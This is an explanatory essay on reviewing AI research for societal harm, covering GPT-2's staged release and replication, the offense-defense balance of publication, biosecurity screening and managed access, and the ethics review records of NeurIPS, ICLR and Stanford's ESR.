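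Early review can achieve less when research is general-purpose. A better way to train neural networks could improve medical scans or surveillance cameras, and reviewers couldn't tell from the proposal which use would prevail. Hagendorff therefore considers it misguided to restrict foundational machine-learning research and would limit any restrictions to very specific applications. Even those trouble him, because they reduce scientific freedom. Early review also doesn't cover research that needs no grant, including much of what companies do.

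Letting reviewers advise on a paper but not block it answers the fear of censorship most directly. Hecht and colleagues are closer to this position than their critics might expect. They would let reviewers reject a paper that misrepresents its likely effects, but would still publish an honest paper that everyone agreed would do more harm than good. Hagendorff's summary of their proposal leaves out this distinction and presents rejection as an option for papers as well as for grant proposals. Instead of blocking harmful papers, Hecht and colleagues want universities to consider a researcher's choice of projects in decisions about jobs and promotion. Researchers could still publish such work, but they may fear losing a promotion more than having a paper rejected.

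Both the Partnership and Hagendorff worry that authors will hide risks if admitting them can lead to rejection. The Partnership would therefore have peer reviewers judge how thoroughly authors discuss the consequences, and let a separate group decide what to do about serious risks. Authors would get credit for discussing a danger honestly even if the paper then went to the second group. But their honesty might still send it there, so the separation would reduce the temptation to hide risks but not remove it.

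*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* records that some people want responsible openness to include selective limits or conditions, while others see openness as mandatory. The first view fits well with a risk threshold, since most work could stay fully open. People who hold the second view could accept reviewers' advice but would have to reject any power to withhold work.

### Where the disagreement can be settled

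Some of the disagreement is about values. A researcher who regards openness as a basic principle may oppose every restriction, whatever the evidence. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement on responsible AI, says that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", but it also supports restricting access when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety.

Whittlestone and Ovadya think most of the disagreement comes from more specific beliefs about the risks of openness and secrecy, whether restrictions work, and how soon far more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects such systems soon has a reason to practise review now, even if current papers are mostly harmless. ESPAI's respondents expected human-level machines much sooner in 2024 than in 2022, which strengthens that reason for anyone who shares their view.

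For review itself, the two sides part on three factual questions:

- Does holding work back reduce harm, or do others soon release the same thing?
- Can reviewers foresee which papers will cause harm?
- Can companies review their own research fairly when they profit from the decision?

The case for each kind of review rests on different assumptions. If withholding work achieves little, reviewers who foresee a danger can still warn the people it threatens. If reviewers can't foresee harm, their warnings and vetoes will be of little use. If only companies fail to judge their own work fairly, universities could keep internal review while companies used outside reviewers.

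## Whether holding work back reduces harm

Withholding a result can keep it from criminals, but it can also keep it from people who would build defences against them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined when each effect is likely to be larger in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They considered only deliberate misuse and protection against it, and left out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress. A laboratory could therefore have good reason to publish a paper even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

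### Who gains more from a publication

A paper gives attackers little help if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway. A government with its own AI researchers might work out a method itself, and attackers can share what they know. A paper also gives them little help if they can't use it, perhaps because they lack the equipment or expertise to turn it into a working tool. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it.

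Each part of a project helps different people. A new scientific insight is most useful to strong teams that were already close to it. Code mainly helps less skilled people, because experts can often rebuild it from the paper. A trained model helps those who can't afford to train one.

Defenders of publication sometimes argue that the most capable attackers, such as states that run disinformation campaigns, could manage without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should consider all the likely wrongdoers, many of whom have much less talent and computing power.

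Defenders, too, may already know what a paper contains. A warning adds little when the misuse is obvious. In some cases the defender is a company like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and is more likely than most attackers to have found the result itself. Attackers then learn more from publication than the defender does.

Defenders who learn something new still need a fix that can reach everyone at risk. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, one building at a time. There is no adequate defence against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a centrifuge design, which helps a country enrich uranium, doesn't help anyone build better bunkers.

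### Why software flaws are a poor model for AI

Software flaws are almost the opposite case. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw on their own, since finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. These features support responsible disclosure.

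People on both sides of the AI debate drew on this example. OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, cited information security to justify immediately releasing his own team's text generator. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post by the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a case for release, and its title refers to software flaws that have no patch yet. Its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

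Shevlane and Dafoe object that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are much harder to change than code. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. No software update can remove that habit, and people would lose something useful if they gave it up. Telling the public to be suspicious may also lead people to doubt true information.

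Automatic detection is the most common answer to this objection, but attackers can adapt to it. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a generator of fake news, partly to develop defences. When they used a detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Detectors may also be impractical to use. Catching cloned voices would require monitoring telephone calls, which would intrude on privacy and raise false alarms about real callers.

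Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research does. They argue from general features of the field and don't count cases, so their conclusion is a reason to examine a risky paper but not to presume that it shouldn't be published. Some AI flaws do resemble software flaws. If a driverless car misreads altered stop signs, its manufacturer may be able to send every car an update.

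### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. Suppose the voice-cloning team is deciding whether to withhold its trained model for six months. All the numbers here are invented:

- Releasing the model now would raise the chance of a wave of fraud during those months by 10 percentage points, after allowing for any help it gives defenders.
- The fraud would cost its victims $20 million.
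- There is a 40% chance that another group will release an equivalent model at once, in which case the delay prevents nothing.
- The delay would cost $0.8 million in lost benefits.

The expected harm that the team avoids by waiting is

0.10 × $20 million × (1 − 0.40) = $1.2 million

This is more than the $0.8 million cost, so the team should wait. The next table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, to make immediate release the better choice.

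| Input | Invented value | Release now if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of misuse | 10% | below 6.7% |
| Cost of the misuse | $20 million | below $13.3 million |
| Chance that someone else releases it | 40% | above 60% |
| Benefit lost through delay | $0.8 million | above $1.2 million |

The team could easily be wrong by that much about any of these numbers. A well-informed guess about rivals may decide the matter for a moderate harm like this one, but it seldom would for a catastrophic harm. If the misuse could cost $20 billion, waiting would be worthwhile even with a 99% chance of a rival release, because the expected harm avoided would still be $20 million. However, the added chance of misuse can be negative. If the model would help banks more than fraudsters, delay does harm whatever rivals do.

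The figures also assume that waiting costs $0.8 million even if a rival publishes. That is right for the credit the team would lose, but not for the patients, who could use the rival's model. If the whole cost fell on patients, an 80% chance of a rival release would reduce the harm avoided to $0.4 million and the benefit lost to $0.16 million, so waiting would still be better. The argument that someone else will publish anyway is therefore strongest when most of the cost of waiting falls on the researchers.

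Shevlane and Dafoe would leave the chance that rivals will publish out of the decision. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every group waited, the harm avoided in this example would rise to $2 million. Asking this question avoids a trap in which each group publishes because it expects the others to, and it suits a body writing a norm for the field. But a single team can't assume that the others will follow the norm, and the unilateralist's curse means that one group that publishes may be enough to make the method public. A norm among researchers also wouldn't stop attackers from discovering the method on their own, so the calculation still has to include that possibility.

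### GPT-2, released in four stages

OpenAI tried such a delay with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would release a technical paper and a much smaller model but withhold the full model, training data and training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving away passwords or money).

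OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it expected the decision to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and letting selected partners study the biggest ones in private.

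| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | about a quarter |
| August | 774 million | half |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | all |

OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller models. The November date comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the intervals between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

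Some of that analysis was worrying. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had helped select the generated text. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

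OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a usable system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. Such high accuracy is needed because most text on a website comes from people. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be by people. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven flagged posts would be by people.

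OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse, though it said it couldn't know about every threat. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no instances of it. The Cornell team had also found that people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the half-size model's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), which made OpenAI more willing to complete the release.

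### The replication, the critics and the reply

In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had released a full-size model, but within days two master's students at Brown University released one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the two students had no previous experience of language modelling and adapted Grover's code. They said the work needed about $50,000 worth of computing time, which Google provided. The students' model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tested.

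Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan released their replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 partly to show that delay was futile and partly because large language models were the best available tools for recognising machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed down work on countermeasures more than it slowed down replication (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). OpenAI's partnerships partly addressed this by letting some defenders study the full model early, but researchers outside the partnerships had to wait or pay for a replication. When OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it gave help with detection as a reason.

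Hugh Zhang argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that secrecy suits "destructive" technologies such as nuclear weapons but not "deceptive" ones, which lose most of their power once the public knows about them. His example was Photoshop. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that pictures could be altered, whereas almost everyone knows it now. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in the online magazine The Gradient, countered that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Public awareness also depends on people having a way to check what they see, and a reader who knows that a machine could have written a product review still can't tell whether one did.

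Other critics objected to how OpenAI handled the release. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thought OpenAI could have done it much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. Oren Etzioni, head of the institute that helped develop Grover, applauded the gradual release but questioned "all the fanfare".

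Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended withholding GPT-2 as practice for more dangerous systems. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, someone had to create them. OpenAI gave a similar reason for keeping to its release schedule after August, when other organisations had already released larger models. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it doesn't show that withholding the model protected anyone.

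### What the GPT-2 case can and cannot show

The absence of known misuse has at least three possible explanations. The delay may have prevented it, few people may have wanted to misuse the model, or OpenAI may not have noticed it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a comparison, such as a similar model released in full at the same time and monitored as closely, but none exists. The replication also made the last part of the delay useless as a test, because anyone could download a comparable model for more than nine weeks before OpenAI's final release.

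The case is more informative about how long a delay can last. OpenAI's lead in public access to a model of this size lasted about six months, but students could reproduce this model for $50,000. A much more expensive model would deter students, though not rival companies.

The GPT-2 case also gives some support to Hagendorff's claim that restraint spreads. Grover's developers and the AI company Hugging Face explicitly adopted similar staged releases, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip maker Nvidia, thought that GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for the delay itself to be useful, but that the precedent might be useful. Still, restraint by several groups did not keep a full-size model private once one team decided to publish.

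Staged release also depends on keeping the model from leaking before its planned release. In 2022 Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and planned to release the model itself later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the model leaked after 12 days. Substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks, months or years, so such an early leak leaves little time for it.

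### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxic molecules

In biology and chemistry the harm can be much greater, which makes a delay easier to justify. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, described how researchers turned a model for finding medicines towards toxic molecules. The team came from a pharmaceutical company in North Carolina, King's College London and Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory. An invitation to a Swiss security conference prompted them to consider how someone might misuse the technology (Hendrix, 2022, *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*). King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that turned into a computational proof.

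Deciding what to withhold was harder here than with GPT-2, because the warning and the dangerous information were nearly the same. A team in this position can withhold its list of molecules and the details of how it altered the model, but it can't warn anyone without revealing that the alteration works. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard.

Whether the warning was worth that risk depends on who already had the idea. The intended readers were companies that use AI to look for drugs, and King's College London called the paper a "wake-up call" for them. If they hadn't already thought of the danger, the warning was useful, because they are few enough to reach and can restrict access to their own models. An attacker with a design on a computer is still far from having a weapon, because they would have to make the substance and use it.

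Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, rejected the alarm as unreasonable, remarking that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. An attacker who can choose a known poison gains little from a new one, so the added chance of misuse in the calculation above is small. If that is right, the paper was fairly safe to publish, but its warning was also less urgent. The argument would be weaker if new substances could escape controls that rely on lists of known ones.

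### Giving sensitive material only to vetted users

The second case concerns that weakness of lists. AI tools can now help to design proteins, but someone still has to make them. Researchers usually do this by ordering the matching DNA from a specialist company, and many of these companies check orders against known dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, studied how to make these checks work for AI-designed proteins. A related report, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, describes the work as an effort across several sectors.

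The screening companies needed the details to improve their software, but the same details could have helped someone evade it. The team published its paper in *Science* and gave the sensitive material to an outside body that vets requests for it. This arrangement, known as managed access, differs from a delay because some people can use the material at once and others may never get it.

Managed access can be better than secrecy even if it is imperfect. In the invented voice-cloning example, withholding the model avoided $1.2 million of expected harm and gave up $0.8 million of benefit, a net gain of $0.4 million. If vetting prevented only three quarters of that harm but preserved half of the benefit, the team would avoid $0.9 million of harm and lose $0.4 million of benefit, a net gain of $0.5 million. Secrecy would be better if the vetting body turned away most honest applicants or let a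 determined attacker through. Someone also has to pay for the vetting for as long as the material remains dangerous.

The screening problem suited this approach because it resembles a software flaw. Most designs must pass through DNA companies, which can update their software without the public having to change its habits. But the fix has not reached every company, and an attacker needs only one that doesn't screen. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls current screening "uneven across industry" and predicts that checks based on lists will miss more AI-generated agents over time. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, said that predicting which new proteins will be dangerous remains a significant challenge.

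Some proposals would therefore restrict DNA synthesis, regardless of what researchers publish. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks US lawmakers to require checks on every order for synthetic DNA and for the equipment that makes it. The signatories include life scientists and AI developers with a wide range of views on AI policy. A legal requirement would also protect against designs that attackers produce themselves, which reviewing papers cannot do.

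AI companies have begun to use managed access for whole models. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that OpenAI has introduced a trusted-user programme for its GPT-Rosalind model and Anthropic has introduced one for Claude Science. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is working on one too. NTI has also shared an early method for screening requests to protein-design tools, and thinks it would be more effective alongside such programmes. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can withdraw a user's access later. To judge these programmes, outsiders would need to know how many legitimate researchers they reject, how long applicants wait and whether approved users ever misuse what they receive.

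Most biological design tools have no such controls. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% had any safety measures in 2025. It also cites an investigation in which the research organisations RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience classed 13 tools as high-risk and in need of immediate action. Eight of them are open-source, so an applicant rejected by one company may be able to download another tool without asking anyone.

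## Whether reviewers can foresee harm: conferences and universities

A laboratory can delay a result or warn potential victims only if someone recognises the danger in time. Two institutions have asked AI researchers to look for such dangers often enough to leave a useful record. Since 2020, NeurIPS has asked authors when they submit their finished papers, while Stanford University has asked researchers before they receive their grant money.

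### The impact statements of 2020

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its possible consequences for society, "both positive and negative". Hecht and colleagues had proposed something similar two years earlier. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) notes that NeurIPS asked reviewers to check whether the broader impact section was adequate but did not reject papers on that ground alone.

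NeurIPS introduced ethics review at the same time. Any technical reviewer could flag a paper that raised an ethical concern. If the paper also had strong technical reviews, the organisers passed it to a pool of ethics advisers. Thirteen papers met both conditions, according to Computational Complexity (2021), a blog about theoretical computer science. NeurIPS rejected four of them on ethical grounds, after the technical reviewers, the area chairs (who oversee groups of papers) and the programme chairs had all taken part in the assessment. It accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing the risks more clearly or removing a problematic dataset, and presumably accepted the other two unchanged.

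Accounts differ on how much power the ethics advisers had. *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022), a study by Liu and colleagues, states that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020, which seems inconsistent with the four rejections. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), an organiser said before the conference that flagged papers would also need a positive assessment from the ethics experts. Perhaps the ban on rejection applied only to the impact statement, so that a paper could be rejected over a serious concern about the research but not over a weak statement.

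The thirteen papers were not all the ones that worried reviewers. If a flagged paper had weak technical reviews, the advisers never saw it.

### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS published in 2020. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. The shortest was two words, "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

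About 10% of papers effectively opted out. NeurIPS allowed this for work that was very theoretical or too general to have a foreseeable application, and the opt-outs were mostly where one would expect them:

| Subject area | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

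Ashurst and colleagues found 74 statements that were hard to classify, such as one in which the researchers wrote that their method "brings risk" without saying what the risk was. They counted 45 of these as opt-outs. The share of opt-outs is between about 7% and 11%, depending on how one treats the ambiguous cases. Either way, most authors tried to write something, including three quarters of the theorists, who were explicitly allowed not to.

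Authors wrote somewhat more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues found that synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Words for strengths appeared about twice as often as words for limitations (1.3 times against 0.6). These counts are crude, because an author who writes "we foresee no negative consequences" uses the word "negative" without naming a harm. Ashurst and colleagues think authors had an incentive to play down harms.

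The topics were mostly familiar, such as privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. Naming a common category of harm is easier than foreseeing how someone might misuse a particular method. The voice-cloning team described earlier could write that "the technology might be misused", or that a fraudster with a short recording might pass a bank's telephone identity check. Only the second statement would help a reviewer decide what to ask for, or a bank decide what to change.

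Close reading can capture this difference, which word counts miss. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos closely read 300 of the statements. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the three researchers examined how positive, specific and certain authors were about consequences, which areas of life they mentioned (including labour, the environment and privacy), and what they recommended for reducing harm.

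The statements may also leave out some harms because of where their authors work. Of the 1,898 papers, 67% had an author at a North American institution, ten had one in South America, and three had one in Africa. Few of these authors would be well placed to notice, for example, that a system would mainly endanger people in Lagos.

### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate section after one year. The 2021 chairs considered an author survey and a workshop, among other things, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and "more flexibility in how they discuss this in their papers". Authors seem to have found the task both unclear and restrictive. Some may have wanted flexibility because they had thoughtful things to say elsewhere in the paper, though others may have wanted to say less.

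NeurIPS replaced the section with a checklist that also covers matters such as reproducibility. One of its questions in 2021 was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion wherever they liked. The checklist is compulsory, and NeurIPS warns in its guidelines that it will reject without review any paper that omits it.

The 2026 version has one question about positive and negative impacts and another about whether the research conforms with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to check whether research can be reproduced, for example, answers "Yes" to both. On impacts, it explains in two sentences that it discusses relief for overworked peer reviewers and the effects on what it calls the social contract of peer review. On ethics, it says the authors reviewed and followed the code. An ethics reviewer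 can use these answers to see where to look, but still has to read the paper to judge whether it considers the right harms.

NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023. The *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) listed eight areas of risk, including safety and security, surveillance and other threats to human rights, deception and harassment, and environmental impact. The guidelines described ethics review as a second round for papers that the programme committee flags. The 2026 process works the same way, so the 2025 process probably did too.

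In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that they advise the main programme committee, which alone accepts or rejects papers. They tell the committee about risks and suggest how authors could reduce them. In rare cases the committee may reject a paper that has "grossly violated" the code. When it did so in the past, it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit the paper. Each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers, mainly between 6 and 20 July, with urgent requests until 13 August.

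Outsiders learn little about these reviews, because NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and authors can publish their ethics reviews only if their paper is accepted. This protects authors from suspicion over a mistaken flag, but it also prevents other researchers from checking whether reviewers flagged the right papers.

### How often reviewers raise concerns, and how often they agree

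NeurIPS published much more detail about 2021 than about 2020. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%.

| NeurIPS main track | Papers that received ethics review | Accepted on condition | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 250 | 8 | 1 |

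The fall in rejections doesn't show that research became more ethical. In 2021 the organisers sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even if it had no chance of acceptance on technical grounds, and they wanted the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive". All eight papers with conditions eventually met them. The chairs rejected the remaining paper because making the necessary changes before the deadline was not realistic. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks had ten more flagged papers, and the organisers rejected one of them partly for ethical reasons.

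Flagged submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites the 2023 chairs, who reported screening 190 flagged papers. Total submissions have grown too, so these counts alone don't show that the average reviewer has become more alert to harm.

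The best available evidence on whether reviewers notice the same problems comes from NeurIPS 2021, which assigned 882 submissions to two independent committees as part of a wider experiment on the consistency of peer review. One committee flagged 23 of these papers and the other flagged 22, but they both flagged only three. A paper flagged by one committee had about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other, compared with about 2% for a paper the first had not flagged. The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but most flags depended on which committee read the paper.

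Specialists disagreed as well. Two ethics reviewers assessed each of 202 flagged papers, and Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply the following split:

| Verdict of the two ethics reviewers | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Both said there was no ethical issue | 35% |
| One said there was no issue and the other disagreed | 26% |
| Neither said there was no issue | 39% |

Some of the mistaken flags had nothing to do with ethics. Reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them or thought the results were badly presented, and they reported plagiarism, which the organisers handle separately. Better instructions could prevent these errors. It would be harder to remove the disagreement between specialists, who had volunteered and knew what the task involved. They also often differed over whether authors had adequately acknowledged a problem.

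Reviewers also failed to flag some papers, which the chairs found late in the process by searching the submissions for keywords. These papers covered generating faces or voices, surveillance, and datasets that their own creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The chairs expressly named papers like the imaginary voice-cloning one as a concern, but its technical reviewers might still have missed it. A keyword search is an easy way to look for known dangers, but the people choosing the keywords can't search for misuses they haven't thought of.

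Most of the flags required little foresight. Reviewers flagged 52 papers, about a fifth of the total, for inappropriate potential applications and impact, the category that most clearly requires a prediction. Many other concerns were about things that had already happened, such as collecting personal data without consent, breaking copyright or underpaying the people who label data. A reviewer can often settle these by asking the authors what they did. Reviewers' record on such questions is therefore little evidence of whether they can predict which papers will help fraudsters years later.

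The move to a checklist in 2021 gave authors more flexibility but may have made reviewers' work harder. Bengio and colleagues found that the checklist's pointers weren't enough, and that ethics reviewers struggled to judge without reading the whole paper whether its authors had considered the issues. Reviewers had four or five papers each and little time to search for the relevant passages. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a designated section on negative impacts makes the job easier.

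### What authors change after a concern

Even an accurate warning achieves little if authors ignore it. Nishi and colleagues examined what happened after reviewers flagged papers at ICLR, which publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Of 2,498 flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later public versions of these papers, checked the likely matches by hand and found 446. It then compared each new version with the original submission, looking only at the parts the reviewer had questioned.

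| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible in relation to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Changes to methods included new data, models or evaluations. Changes to procedures included asking for consent, removing identifying details and restricting access to data. Nishi and colleagues conclude that ethics flags seldom redirect research.

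The NeurIPS results make the 83% of papers without such changes seem less damning. If about a third of flags at ICLR were also mistaken, many of the 217 papers may have needed no change. In other cases, the reviewer may have wanted only a change of wording. At NeurIPS in 2021, ethics reviewers often asked authors only to reflect on an issue and discuss it in the paper. Nishi and colleagues accurately count such revisions as a failure to change the research, but the authors may have done everything they were asked to do.

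The 17% may also be too high or too low as a measure of the flags' influence. Authors may have changed their methods for technical reasons, and some apparent responses turned out to be practices the authors already followed. But the study could not include researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag, which is where flags would have had the most influence.

To learn more about motives, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had mentioned ethics, and the others discussed technical matters. The team also asked 25 authors for interviews, and three agreed. One described peer review as closer to a "coin flip" than to a reason for changing the research. Three people can't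 represent the field, but their indifference makes sense if other reviewers are unlikely to raise the same objection.

If the 13% chance of a repeated flag in the NeurIPS experiment also applied at the next conference, authors who resubmitted a flagged paper unchanged would escape another flag about seven times in eight. This estimate rests on three papers from a different conference, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, it supports Nishi and colleagues' main recommendation that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier flags and explain whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then examine the issue without seeing the previous verdict. This rule would mostly burden honest authors unless conferences could check for undisclosed flags.

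### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) gives a panel more leverage by holding back funding. Its founders wanted it to cover the risks to society that human-subjects committees leave out. In a Q&A published by Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences, David Magnus, a bioethicist and one of the founders, recalls a project on wearable robots. The researchers had carefully considered the risks to people testing the devices, but not the privacy problems that could arise once the public wore them.

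The process has five steps, which Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* sets out:

1. Applicants submit a short statement with their grant proposal. They describe the most serious risks to society, to groups within it and to other societies, and explain how the design of the project will reduce them.
2. The funding programme judges the proposals on merit and sends only those it wants to fund to the ESR.
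3. A panel of faculty members from several disciplines reads the statements. It may point out other risks, suggest people to consult or propose changes.
4. The researchers reply in writing and may commit themselves to further measures. This exchange takes one to two weeks.
5. The panel makes a recommendation to the funding programme, which then releases the money.

The panel doesn't try to eliminate every possible harm, but it tells the funder if it thinks no reasonable precaution would make a project's benefits outweigh its risks. This gives it a way to stop research, but the founders describe the process as collaboration rather than policing.

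The ESR first worked with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), in a round that Magnus put at roughly 35 to 40 proposals. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, surveyed and interviewed researchers who had gone through the review. All survey respondents were willing to submit future projects to the ESR, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their research. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of affected people, dual use (research that can serve both good and harmful ends) and unrepresentative data.

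These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group. Judging by the published margins of error, about 26 people answered, and about 15 of them reported an influence. With so few responses, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The researchers were also judging their own conduct in a process run by colleagues and tied to their funding. Even so, they could easily have complained about red tape, as Michael Bernstein, the computer scientist among the founders, had expected.

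### Later results from Stanford

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for projects worth more than $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024) gave these figures in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much academic research, along with the risks that arose most often:

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
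| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Making existing inequalities worse | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors or malfunctions | 34% |
| Leaving affected communities out of the design | 26% |
| Users misapplying the tool or misreading its results | 23% |

The ESR panel raised the risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of projects. Most of these projects will presumably never help a criminal, so the panel isn't identifying the few dangerous ones. This matters less for the ESR than it would for a conference deciding what to reject, because the ESR's warnings lead to a conversation about precautions. But a funder could not use these warnings to decide which projects to stop.

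Individual cases illustrate what the panel can foresee. One team proposed an AI tool for diagnosing certain cancers. The discussion covered the possibility that insurers would use the results to deny claims and that the tool would repeat existing racial and economic differences in cancer care. Another team wanted to use a language model to help teachers adapt lessons to individual pupils, and recognised that a badly adjusted tool could leave struggling pupils further behind.

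The clearest case of foresight concerned an algorithm for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic. Examples in the ESR's template helped the applicants realise that someone could use the algorithm to find poisons, the same danger that Urbina and colleagues demonstrated with a drug-discovery model. The applicants promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor its use. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the ESR for help. This led the ESR to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

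The case shows that scientists can recognise a serious misuse before they build the tool if someone asks the right question. But neither the team nor the panel had a ready solution.

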